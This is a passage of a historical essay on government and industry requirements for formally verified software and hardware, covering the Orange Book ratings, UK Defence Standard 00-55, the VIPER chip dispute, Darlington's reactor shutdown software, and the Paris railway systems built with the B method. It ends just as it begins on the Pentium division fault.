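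The evaluator was a new centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks those of other countries. Schaefer was the centre's chief scientist. The centre evaluated products free of charge and published the results in a list that vendors could cite in advertisements and procurement officers could cite in specifications.

The table lists the classes from lowest to highest, with the number of evaluations completed at each, added up from Lipner's yearly figures. Some products were evaluated more than once, so there were fewer products than evaluations.

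| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | Nothing; the product had failed to reach a higher class | – |
| **C1** | Controls that keep users out of each other's data | 1 |
| **C2** | Individual logins and a record of security-related events | 32 |
| **B1** | Classification labels and compulsory rules on access | 28 |
| **B2** | A formal model of the security policy and attention to covert channels | 6 |
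| **B3** | A core small enough to analyse, which checks every access | 5 |
| **A1** | Formal specification and verification of the design | 4 |

The centre's advisers disagreed about whether to have ranked classes. A MITRE report proposed letting developers pick the requirements that suited each application from a menu. Schell, by then the centre's deputy director, objected that procurement officers knew how to buy things but not how to compare technical ideas, so they needed a simple ranking. Schaefer says Schell's eloquence settled the dispute.

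An A1 system had the same security functions as a B3 system but needed stronger evidence. The developer began with a formal model of the security policy, usually Bell and LaPadula's. It then wrote a formal top-level specification, a mathematical description of what the trusted part of the system does when other programs call it. The developer had to use a verification tool approved by the centre to show that the specification was consistent with the model, partly by proof and partly by informal argument. It also had to analyse the specification formally for covert channels.

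A1 therefore verified the design but not the code. A programmer could make a mistake when turning the specification into a working kernel, and the proof would still be valid. Early drafts had a higher class, A2, that required proof down to the code, but Schaefer says the centre removed it in 1983 because it made no sense to define a class beyond the state of the art.

Figures from the period support the decision to stop requiring code proofs, which was due to technical difficulty rather than competition. On one project, highly trained specialists each verified two to six lines of code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists in all. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly seven to twenty years to verify the 10,000-line kernel of the first A1 system.

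Robert Boyer and J Moore, two leading experts on automated proof, thought that what remained was worthless. They called it a "travesty of mathematical proof", because the people who wrote the specification and the people who wrote the code might work entirely separately. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that a vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone had proved everything. He thought proofs about the design brought benefits soonest, because their real use was to find flaws, and a proof about code was irrelevant if the specification was wrong.

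Both had a point. On Autodin II, a military network that the Pentagon cancelled in 1982, the code was finished before the formal specification, so the team ended up deriving the specification from the code. The same company did better on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network. It taught the programmers the formal notation and had the proof team check their code, which uncovered problems early.

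### Ratings without orders

Vendors paid no fee for an evaluation, but it took time and staff. Work on Blacker started in 1984, and the system received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Honeywell's Scomp, a secure communications computer, had earned the first A1 in 1985. The approved tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so Honeywell's team did much of the analysis by hand.

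Vendors had trouble even in the lower classes. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1. Lipner says that people at the time attributed the lower rating to the lack of a control to keep data from deleted files out of new ones, and that IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the system too much. A competing product that had the control was rated C2.

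The evaluators also asked for extensive design documents that the Orange Book did not require at that level, arguing that they could not understand the products without them. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers never used. In 1988, an evaluator wrote on the scheme's discussion forum that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant.

Vendors might have accepted this if the systems had sold well. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original Scomps and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with a B3 rating, so it dropped the formal work. IBM built a version of the Xenix operating system to class B2, then gave it to a security company that Walker had founded.

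MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building a highly secure system and getting it evaluated took so long that the product was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Agencies asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived or weakened the requirement and bought something cheaper and newer. With its development costs spread over few sales, the secure product became even more expensive.

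The government then settled for a lower standard. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy worked, in Lipner's account, because most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation and agencies could hardly buy anything else. But C2 required no formal proof of security and no rules separating users with different clearances. By 1996, the military was increasingly using Microsoft's Windows NT, whose C2 rating applied only to a computer with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled.

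### Digital's VAX security kernel

The Digital Equipment Corporation came close to selling an A1 system but decided not to. It conceived the project in 1981, judged it feasible in 1982, and had a research prototype by 1984. The product was a security kernel for the company's VAX computers, built as a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that lets several operating systems share one machine as if each had its own. The kernel would keep their secret data separate.

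The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with about 1,000 instructions in the kernel MITRE built in the 1970s to demonstrate the idea. The team never completed the formal top-level specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines, and admitted that the proof work and the programming were never as closely linked as they had wanted. Digital kept the development machine off the company network and in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory to guard against sabotage.

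Full testing at customers' sites began in late 1989 and went very well. The builders were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990.

Lipner, whose history of the Orange Book supplied much of this account, was the manager who made that decision. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better business than "living with an unprofitable offering". He is well placed to explain why Digital stopped, but his later verdict that customers did not want such systems is also a defence of his own decision. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users.

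MacKenzie and Pottinger report several reasons why the market looked so small. The State Department's strict export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems threatened sales even to close NATO allies. To save development time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in a building, and potential users complained. The VAX model that the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and was slower and more expensive than newer models. Most fundamentally, Digital was about to offer a secure time-sharing system when much of the world had moved to individual workstations. Digital had plans to deal with these problems but did not believe sales would ever repay the cost.

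These reasons are connected, because a product that had taken eight years was bound to run on old hardware, and Digital had left out Ethernet to save time. It is unclear how much of the eight years was spent on verification, so the case does not show exactly how much delay proof causes. Above C2, buyers had no rule to follow, and the competition came from ordinary computers that agencies were still free to buy. The case therefore does not show that Digital feared losing sales to a rival that obeyed the same rule but skipped verification.

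### Did the government break the bargain?

On one reading, the government let the vendors down. It asked for verified computers, had companies spend years building them, and then bought other products. It also limited what the companies could sell abroad, partly because adversaries with secure computers would be harder for American intelligence to spy on. The case for restricting exports was therefore strongest for the most secure systems. Rivalry between states thus both created the demand for verified computers and restricted their market.

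The controls also affected research. Once the centre endorsed a verification tool, the tool became subject to export control, and its developers had to convert it to run on Multics, an operating system the centre used, while the rest of the world was moving to stand-alone machines. Walker complained that officials were killing the technologies they should have been promoting.

On the other reading, the criteria addressed a problem that few customers had. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their records than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances for the labels to enforce. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found the Orange Book's emphasis on disclosure excessive for many commercial users, and noted that it barely covered networks. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers neither required nor would use the compulsory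 access rules central to the higher classes.

Even military users had doubts. Lipner cites informal reports that the rules worked well enough at the Pentagon data centre, but in a Navy experiment with secure messaging, a system built on Bell and LaPadula's model proved almost unusable. Cheaper computers probably also weakened the case for such systems, since an agency that can afford separate machines for secret and unclassified work has less need for one that can safely hold both.

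The second reading explains the commercial market better. Banks had no duty to buy A1 systems and little use for them, and changing export policy would not have altered that. This reading also fits the outcome of C2, which required features ordinary customers could use, such as individual logins and audit records. These features are now common, although Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

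The first reading is more convincing for the military market. The Pentagon had said for a decade that it needed these systems, and four evaluations showed that companies could meet the A1 requirement. Export controls cannot explain why American agencies, which could buy freely, bought so few. The more likely reason is that the officials who wrote the criteria did not choose the computers. A procurement officer who insisted on A1 got an older and more expensive machine, while the harm from a leak would fall mostly on the agency and the country as a whole rather than on the officer.

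A binding rule for buyers might have changed this, since vendors did respond when "C2 by '92" required agencies to buy rated products. But vendors could get a C2 rating for a product they already sold. An A1 mandate would have left agencies with almost nothing to choose from for years, and they might have obtained exemptions instead. Whether the extra security would have justified the cost is also unknown. The estimate that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year came from a panel that wanted research money, at a time when most agencies could only get big shared computers.

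### The Common Criteria

The American scheme was open only to American vendors, and other countries set up their own. Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic then needed two evaluations. To end this duplication, governments agreed in the 1990s on the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. By 2014, seventeen countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

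The Common Criteria largely abandoned Schell's ladder. European governments, including Britain's, had noticed that the Orange Book demanded the most proof from the systems with the most functions, so a simple device could not earn a high rating however thoroughly its maker had verified it. Britain introduced a requirement for formal methods in military software at around this time. The new criteria graded assurance separately from functions, so a vendor could apply formal verification to a product small enough for the method to work. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote one of the people behind the Orange Book, who feared that buyers would now pick and choose, and "get hurt real bad".

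Early evaluations under the Common Criteria still required heavy paperwork. Meanwhile, independent researchers had begun to publish flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. This is damaging evidence against the evaluation of ordinary products, but much weaker evidence about A1, since so few systems reached that level.

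Some national schemes were questioning the process by 2005, and the members eventually decided that detailed examination of products brought no benefit. They turned to narrow lists of security features and tests of whether each one worked. In March 2014, the American scheme, successor to the centre that had written the Orange Book, stated that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. That year, Lipner could find only one high-assurance system of the kind the Orange Book had called for still on sale, an updated Scomp from BAE Systems.

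## Defence Standard 00-55: Britain requires formal methods for military software

American agencies could always buy a computer without an A1 rating, and A1 required proof only about a system's design. Britain's Ministry of Defence went further in April 1991, when it issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which required suppliers to use formal methods to specify and verify safety-critical software. The ministry was worried about lives rather than secrets, and as the customer it could write the requirement into its contracts.

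### Which software the rule covered

The Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991) applied to all defence equipment software that a project had designated safety critical. A companion, Interim Defence Standard 00-56, dealt separately with the safety of the whole system. It set out how engineers should find the hazards in a piece of equipment and decide which parts were critical.

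In *Safety Management*, ministry official Geary (1991) explains the reasoning behind the companion standard. Software is not dangerous on its own, so engineers had to start from the accidents that the whole system could cause in use. They then worked down through its parts, examined the most critical ones most closely, and recorded their findings in a hazard log. 00-55 applied to any software component they found to be critical, and projects without critical software avoided the expense. The ministry had no equivalent of 00-55 for computer hardware.

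Most civil standards treat a system as safe once it stops, but if a gun defending a ship against attack stops, the crew may die. Defence Standard 00-56 therefore let engineers weigh the hazards a weapon creates against the greater hazards it protects people from.

### The dispute over the draft

*The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces the standards to work inside the ministry in the early 1980s and describes the 1989 release of the drafts as controversial. The argument was mostly about the place of formal methods in 00-55. In April 1989, Tim Sainsbury, a defence minister, told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989).

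Later that month, an MP asked why the ministry was writing its own standard when the International Electrotechnical Commission was preparing one for civilian industry, and whether companies would have to obey both (Hansard, 1989). Sainsbury replied that no adequate standard existed for defence equipment, and that officials were trying to keep the two as similar as possible. The question mattered for trade because a company that sold mainly to civilian or foreign customers would have to recover the cost of a purely British requirement from a small part of its sales.

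The draft came out in May. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it. In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (2004), Amey recalls that at the launch of the interim standard at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), the ministry's laboratory at Malvern, industry representatives "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work" but had no other ideas for improving software. Thomas and Amey both had an interest in the matter, since Thomas co-founded Praxis, a software company that specialised in formal methods, and Amey worked there.

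The objectors had reasonable concerns about cost, tools and the supply of trained people. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods*, describe a debate in which critics held that the cost of the techniques severely limited their use. Just before the standard appeared, Ould (1991), in *Testing*, compared its testing requirements with what was then possible and set tool makers a challenge, although he worked for Praxis. Jones and Thomas think the shortage of trained people was probably the greatest difficulty in early uses of formal methods. Praxis could teach a computer science graduate to read a formal specification in five days, but learning to write a good one required working on a project with people who already could.

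Fear of being undercut is a less convincing explanation for the opposition. If a customer imposes the same requirement on every bidder, none can win the order by skipping it. But the requirement would cost much more for contractors without trained staff, who would have to hire them or pay a firm like Praxis, and who might lose work to companies that already had the skills. Amey suggests that managers asked their best programmers for advice, and that those programmers had a personal motive to object because they owed their standing to the old way of working.

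The mandate had supporters inside and outside the ministry. RSRE had been developing formal methods for software for about 15 years, and its research had led to commercial tools for analysing programs. In *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, Bradley (1993) considered the standard particularly significant for users of Z, a mathematical notation for specifications, because it imposed formal methods on a large and influential industry.

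In the end the ministry kept the mandate. It revised the companion standard after trials of the 1989 draft on live projects showed that it classified hazards too simply. The new version let fields with mature safety rules rely on those rules instead of a deep analysis, and counted the human operator as part of the system. The trials also showed why contractors worried about cost. Geary reports that firms hired to assess a system found it hard to quote a fixed price, because nobody had experience of the tasks and the workload depended on another company's documents.

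### VIPER: a chip sold as proved

Meanwhile, the ministry's own researchers were involved in a dispute about what "proved" meant. RSRE had designed VIPER, a simple microprocessor that would halt when it detected an error, for safety-critical equipment. In January 1988 Charter Technologies received a licence to exploit the work commercially. That April, Sainsbury expected critical defence equipment to use the chip from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). An advertisement that year promised a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

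NASA commissioned two researchers at a Texas company to check the claim, and they published their findings in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991). RSRE had described the chip at four levels. The top level stated what each instruction does to the chip's registers and memory. The next, the major-state level, broke an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and carrying it out. The third described the main blocks of the chip, such as the arithmetic unit, and the lowest described the circuit of logic gates. To show that the chip conformed to its specification, somebody had to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above it.

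| Link | What the researchers did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Top level to major states** | RSRE wrote a proof by hand; Avra Cohn of Cambridge found errors in the description, corrected them and completed a proof by computer | A link from the major states to the blocks |
| **Top level to blocks** | Cohn worked out what the blocks compute for each kind of instruction | Proof that the results match the top level |
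| **Blocks to gates** | RSRE ran simulations with more than 6,000 input patterns | Proof that the patterns covered every case |

Cohn's finished proof took six months and more than a million steps of inference. It showed why a computer should check such work, since RSRE's hand proof had accepted a major-state description in which the chip tested the previous instruction for legality instead of the one it had just fetched. RSRE had written that description only to help with the proof, so the mistake did not affect the real chip. For the same reason, the only complete proof did not verify the circuit.

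The proof also had gaps at lower levels. The arithmetic unit handled 32 bits, too many for RSRE's simulation method, so the team simulated 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments to justify how the slices fitted together. Even a complete chain of proofs would have left out some of the features that made VIPER attractive. The top-level specification assumed that memory always responds, so no proof against it could show that the chip halts when memory fails to respond.

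Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", although they thought its designers had specified it more thoroughly than conventional engineering would allow. Hunt had verified his own processor by stricter methods, so he had a stake in a strict definition. But Cohn, whom RSRE had hired, had reached a similar conclusion. In a foreword to the report, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, accepted that, in strict mathematical terms, no one can justifiably claim a proof of any physical device.

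*User threatens court action over MoD chip* (1990) reports that the chip's first commercial user, an Australian company building a control system for railway signals and crossings, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. In 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging that it had negligently misrepresented what the chip could do and how large its market would be. The ministry denied this. Charter ceased trading in May and, as Hansard confirms, went into liquidation, so no court ruled on its claim.

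In the ministry's public answer, the minister Kenneth Carlisle said there was a "debate among theoreticians" about the word "proved". He said that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design, but that none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used the chip (Hansard (1991)).

VIPER's design may well have been sound, but a customer who pays for a proof is buying evidence to put before a regulator or a court, and a sound design alone does not provide it. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) thought the row revealed "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'". Without an agreed meaning, a rival that completed every step would have struggled to show buyers why its chip deserved a higher price. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, had already warned about devices being marketed as "mathematically proved", and wanted sellers to state in what sense and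 to what extent a device had been verified. A law that requires proof has to make sellers state this, by specifying which levels the proof must connect and who checks it.

### What the rule cost in practice

The best-documented test of 00-55 is SHOLIS, a computer that tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe in the current wind and sea. The ministry made the interim standard mandatory for the project. Praxis specified the system in Z and wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada that suits mathematical analysis. Praxis then proved that the code matched the specification, but did not prove that the program would always finish its calculations.

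Amey reports that proof removed more errors per hour of work than unit testing, in which programmers test each piece of code separately. Proof work on the specification was especially useful because it exposed subtle flaws before anyone had written code. Sea trials and early use revealed no errors. He concludes that a supplier could follow the standard without exorbitant cost, even with the slow computers and crude tools of the time.

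However, acceptance testing found a few problems late in the project, some of them in requirements that the formal specification did not cover. For example, the system had to keep working while someone pulled out and replaced a circuit board, and Z could not express this.

Praxis had good results outside the mandate too. Amey says that an air traffic information system Praxis delivered in 1992 had about 0.75 faults per thousand lines of code, nearly ten times better than comparable systems, at no extra cost. Lockheed used SPARK for software in its C-130J transport aircraft and spent a quarter of what it had expected on development, mainly because it had to do much less retesting. Two academics who studied the air traffic system agreed that formal methods can contribute to very reliable code, but Jones and Thomas note that the two academics had many reservations.

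Even if formal methods save money, one reason companies resisted them is that the work comes early and the savings come late. Jones and Thomas say this made it hard to persuade customers to invest. Another reason is that these results come from a firm with unusually skilled staff. SHOLIS showed that the requirement was technically feasible, at least for a small system built by experts, but not what the same work would have cost a large contractor starting from scratch.

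### From a technique to a safety case

The Ministry of Defence replaced the interim version in August 1997. The new standard, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), covered safety-related software in general, not just the most critical. It graded its demands by integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 on which higher levels meant the software had to be more dependable. Escher Technologies, a company that sells verification tools, says that formal specification was mandatory at levels 3 and 4. At lower levels a supplier could leave out some techniques if it justified doing so.

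The main break came in December 2004, with a new edition of 00-56. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (2005), the ministry stopped prescribing processes and instead set goals, asking the supplier for a safety case that argued from compelling evidence that the equipment met them. This gave suppliers more freedom, especially when they used off-the-shelf components. McDermid writes in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* that the suggestions for change came from industry's experience with the old standards and from the ministry's review of its standards.

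For a system like SHOLIS, an inspector under the old rule would check whether the supplier had written a formal specification and proved the code against it. Under the new rule, the inspector would decide whether the supplier had made a convincing case that the display will not mislead a pilot. The case covers the circuit boards as well as the code, and the supplier may support it with proofs, tests or a record of safe service. Judging such a case is harder than noticing that a proof is missing, because an inspector who finds the argument weak must explain why to engineers who know the system better. Hamilton expected both suppliers and the ministry's buyers to need new skills.

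The Ministry of Defence declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005 and expected the new 00-56 to guide software suppliers. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, says that such guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts. The ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) made the new approach permanent, and Escher notes that it called for safety arguments to rest mainly on analysis rather than testing. The document still gave no detailed advice on building a software safety case. Suppliers kept using the old 00-55, which remained one of the most downloaded defence standards, and the ministry decided to reissue it for clarity and consistency.

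The reissued standard did not bring back the mandate. According to Jones and Thomas, it recommended civil standards, including IEC 61508, the international standard whose development MPs had asked about in 1989. At its highest integrity level, IEC 61508 allows a continuously operating safety function to fail no more than once in 100 million hours. One machine would have to run for more than 11,000 years to reach that total, so testing alone can hardly show that software meets the limit. IEC 61508 only recommends formal methods, even at this level.

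### Lobbying or a badly designed rule?

Companies fought the mandate hardest in 1989, but the ministry still issued it in 1991 and renewed it six years later. These dates don't fit well with the idea that industry wore the ministry down. The ministry later gave up the mandate, after consulting industry, because off-the-shelf components come from manufacturers whose other customers do not ask for proofs. A ministry that insists on proof must pay for it alone or do without the component, much as the Pentagon had to choose between A1 systems and newer computers.

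Engineers also had good grounds for disliking a rule that prescribed a technique. SHOLIS met demanding formal requirements and still had problems that the formal model could not represent, while the work on VIPER was called proof even though it fell far short of that. These are reasons to add other requirements while still requiring formal methods where they work. The ministry could have kept proof as the default for critical code and let suppliers argue for an alternative. Harlan Mills of IBM had found a similar compromise. Programmers in his division had to explain why each loop in a program achieved its aim, and the company's standard gave an example of how to do so but did not require them to follow it.

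The evidence of industry pressure is stronger for the international standard, IEC 61508. Jones and Thomas write that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory at its highest level. If so, companies that had failed to stop the British rule kept a similar one out of the standard that the ministry later recommended. Jones and Thomas do not give the companies' reasons, and cost or doubts about the methods could explain the resistance as well as competition could.

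A buyer can resist formal proof even when it has no competitors. Thomas attended a meeting at National Air Traffic Services (NATS), which controls aircraft over Britain, before NATS ordered a new control system. Someone at the meeting objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs as evidence of safety, the regulator might always demand evidence that strong. NATS ordered the system anyway, and the contractor, Praxis's successor, used Z and SPARK to build it.

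## Reactors, trains and chips: where proof was adopted

The American and British militaries struggled to keep requiring proof, largely because they also wanted products that came without it. Three civilian industries adopted proof more successfully. In Canada, the nuclear regulator would not license a power station until the owner had checked its shutdown software against a mathematical specification. In Paris, the transport authority needed convincing before it would let software run trains closer together. Intel had no regulator to satisfy, but it took up proof in earnest after a fault in one of its chips cost it $475 million.

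### Darlington's shutdown software

The Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a solution of gadolinium nitrate. Darlington was the first Canadian station where software determined when to trigger these systems. Ontario Hydro, a provincially owned utility, owned the station, and AECL, a federally owned company, was the developer. They expected computers to save about C$1 million.

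For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed people on both sides of the dispute that followed. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, helped fund the survey. In 1982 the board had said it had no objection in principle to shutdown by computer, but in 1985 it found that the developers had departed from their own development plan and begun coding before the specification was issued.

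In 1987 the regulator hired David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University. He found the documents so poor that nobody could tell whether the software was good enough, and he recommended restructuring the software. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused. They argued that the code had a good history and no known safety problem, and that rewriting it could introduce new errors. By January 1989 the two sides were at an impasse and the station was nearly ready to run. Parnas then suggested keeping the code and comparing it mathematically with a precise statement of what it was meant to do.

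Three teams carried out the comparison. AECL's team turned the informal requirements into tables, in a style that came from a US Navy aircraft project. An Ontario Hydro team worked backwards from the code, writing a table for each subroutine that gave its outputs purely in terms of its inputs. The third team then compared the two sets of tables.

Suppose, for example, that the computer must shut the reactor down when the pressure *p* reaches 100, and must stick to its previous decision between 95 and 100 so that it does not flicker on and off. If the programmer has typed ">" where the requirement has "≥", the comparison looks like this:

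| Pressure | Required output | Output worked out from the code |
|---|---|---|
| ***p* < 95** | No shutdown | No shutdown |
| **95 ≤ *p* < 100** | Same as before | Same as before |
| ***p* = 100** | Shutdown | Same as before |
| ***p* > 100** | Shutdown | Shutdown |

A test would reveal this mistake only if it used a pressure of exactly 100. At Darlington, Ontario Hydro's safety division examined each discrepancy, and the developers changed the code only where safety was at stake.

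The teams had no formal methods tools, so they compared the tables by hand and laid them out in Microsoft Excel. At one point up to 30 people worked on the inspection. Alan Wassyng, a consultant whom Ontario Hydro had hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The inspection ran from August 1989 to February 1990 and took about 35 person-years. The paperwork for each shutdown system filled 25 thick binders, although the programs were small. By one count, the first system had about 2,500 executable lines, and most of the rest of the listing was comments.

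Parnas says the review found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that their software had been good enough all along and that they needed the mathematics only to get the licence. Craigen and colleagues report that the developers did change the code in a few places where safety was an issue.

### The price of checking late

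The shutdown computers cost about C$16 million, including C$4 million for checking. The delay cost far more, because Ontario Hydro paid C$20 million in interest for each month without a licence. On the lowest estimate, the software held up the licence for two to three months, at a cost of C$40 million to C$60 million. Parnas points out that the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings, so the software may not have caused all of that loss.

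Competition cannot explain Ontario Hydro's resistance, because no rival could have opened Darlington in its place. Delay hurt the utility because an expensive station built with borrowed money stood idle, not because customers went elsewhere, as they did in the two-developer game.

The regulator also got less than it wanted. In its licence letter of February 1990, it called the software acceptable for the present but "unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) adds that the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems in the meantime, because the regulator feared that it could not judge even a small change without repeating the whole verification.

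Ontario Hydro and AECL then wrote a standard for safety-critical software, kept the regulator informed as they worked out the detailed procedures, and rebuilt the systems to be easier to check. They compared the requirements with the design and the design with the code, rather than comparing the requirements directly with the code. They isolated the parts most likely to change, and specified constants as ranges so that an engineer could adjust a setting within its range without a new proof. Instead of examining everything, the regulator picked a part of the finished software and had the developers walk it through that part. Because the developers could not predict the choice, they had to do all of the work properly.

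Lawford and Wassyng complain that people often cite the first verification to dismiss the whole method. Wassyng took part in that verification, so he isn't neutral, but the complaint seems fair because much of the expense came from checking code written without verification in mind. Britain had the same experience with its Sizewell B reactor. Westinghouse had already written about 100,000 lines of protection software without a formal specification when the British regulator asked for formal verification. According to Jones and Thomas, the work lasted from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million. In a review, the operator, Nuclear Electric, attributed the high cost largely to translating the specification documents by hand.

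Darlington also made some managers wary of software. Craigen and colleagues report that these managers put off replacing old hardware with computers, even where the change made economic and technical sense, because they feared uncontrollable licensing costs. Ontario Hydro had considered going back to hardware at Darlington, but the specialised parts would have taken a year to arrive. If the parts had been in stock, the utility would probably have abandoned the software instead of verifying it.

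### SACEM and the Paris transport authority

Line A of the RER, the Paris regional railway, was the most overloaded line in the city. Its operator, the transport authority RATP, wanted to cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two, which would increase capacity by 25 per cent and make building another line unnecessary. Drivers could not safely run trains that close together with conventional signals alone. RATP and the national railway, SNCF, therefore ordered SACEM, a system that calculates a safe speed for each train and applies the emergency brake if the driver exceeds it.

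SACEM was the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role. RATP was both customer and certifier, so the suppliers had to convince it before any train could run with the system. But GEC Alsthom, the supplier leading the consortium, was the first to push for formal methods, and RATP was initially sceptical. Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom told Craigen and colleagues that he had chosen formal methods because nobody could test such a system exhaustively.

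The consortium began with a method from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. For each procedure in the program, an engineer writes down what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards, then proves that the code leads from one to the other. This exposed bugs, some of them dangerous, but it did not show that the 132 separately proved procedures would together keep a train safe. RATP wanted to "validate the validation", so a team that included RATP and SNCF staff wrote a new specification using the B method of the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. They worked down from it towards the code while others worked up from the Hoare proofs, and they found 15 to 20 differences where the two met.

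The verified part of SACEM had about 9,000 lines of code, and the formal work took 120,000 hours, or roughly 13 hours per line. This work did not reduce the amount of testing, and RATP still spent about 18 months studying the system before it entered service in August 1988. The suppliers believed that proof had not raised the overall cost, but they had no figures to support this. Even if they were wrong, RATP was comparing the system's cost with that of a new railway line.

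### Line 14 and the B method

RATP later chose B for Line 14, the first fully automatic metro line in Paris. Atelier B (2021), a presentation on the main software tool for B, links this decision to an automated line in Lyon whose automatic pilot had budget and schedule problems. RATP, SNCF and a French transport research institute also shared the cost of a five-year, €3 million programme to make a prototype B tool fit for industrial use. The customers paid for tools that no single supplier had much reason to build.

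In the B method, engineers begin with a specification and turn it into a program by *refinement*, proving each step as they go. For a line with 100 sections of track, the specification might require that a computer never let a train into a section that another train occupies.

1. **Specification.** The engineer defines a set called *occupied*, which contains the numbers of the sections in use. The computer may admit a train to section *s* only if *s* is not in the set, and it then adds *s*. The engineer proves that no sequence of such steps can put two trains in one section.
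2. **Refinement.** Computers store bits more easily than sets, so the engineer replaces the set with a row of 100 bits and states the link between them, which is that bit *s* is 1 exactly when *s* is in *occupied*. The engineer must then prove that every operation on the bits preserves this link and never admits a train that the specification would keep out.
3. **Code.** The engineer rewrites the operations as simple assignments and loops, proves that these match the previous version, and runs a translator that turns them into a programming language such as Ada.

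At each step, the tool generates small statements called proof obligations, which a person or a program must prove. If the engineer forgets to set bit *s* to 1 after admitting a train, one of these obligations will be false and therefore impossible to prove, so the engineer will find the mistake before the program runs.

Line 14's engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which yielded 86,000 lines of Ada. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, reports that such projects proved every proof obligation. Engineers had to guide the tool by hand through 3.3 to 8.1 per cent of the obligations, or 1,400 to 2,200. The higher figures imply about 27,000 obligations in total for Line 14.

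People with a commercial interest in B reported that functional testing of the Line 14 software after the proofs found no bugs. The customer, RATP, was also impressed. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes RATP's Claude Hennebert, who wrote in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY, which distributes the B tool, reports that the software was still in use after 25 years. These results concern only the code. On SACEM, B could not express real-time constraints, so the engineers had to check timing by simulation.

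### Why the suppliers kept selling proof

GEC Alsthom kept using formal methods after RATP was satisfied. It used B in a speed-control system for SNCF, which planned to equip about 4,000 trains, and in another for the Calcutta metro. The company told Craigen and colleagues that it saw proof as a safety argument for export markets. Siemens, whose rail business had built the Line 14 software, used B again for the shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport and for New York's Canarsie line.

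The work had also become much cheaper. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* breaks down the effort on the Canarsie line, where the safety software on board the trains alone was bigger than all the safety software of Line 14:

| Task | Person-months |
|---|---|
| **Turning the requirements into a formal specification** | 28 |
| **Refining the specification into Ada** | 9 |
| **Proving what the tool could not prove alone** | 9 |
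| **Functional testing** | 9 |

The later project's total is less than five person-years, while SACEM's 120,000 hours come to about 75 person-years for a program a fraction of the size. This comparison overstates the improvement, because translated code has more lines than handwritten code and the company could draw on earlier work. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) says that suppliers reuse existing B models as much as possible for new metros. Even so, the labor required fell sharply, and specification made up half of what remained.

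On the airport shuttle, engineers needed only 4.6 person-months to prove by hand what the tool could not. A rival starting from nothing would have had to train staff, buy tools and build its own models. So the demand for proof, at first a burden on the suppliers, gave them an advantage, at least with customers who asked for it.

### The Pentium division fault

Intel launched the Pentium processor in 1993. Anyone with an affected chip could reproduce its most famous error by dividing 4195835 by 3145727. The correct answer to eight decimal places is 1.33382045, but the Pentium gave 1.33373907. Multiplying the wrong answer by 3145727 gives 4195579, which is 256 less than 4195835.

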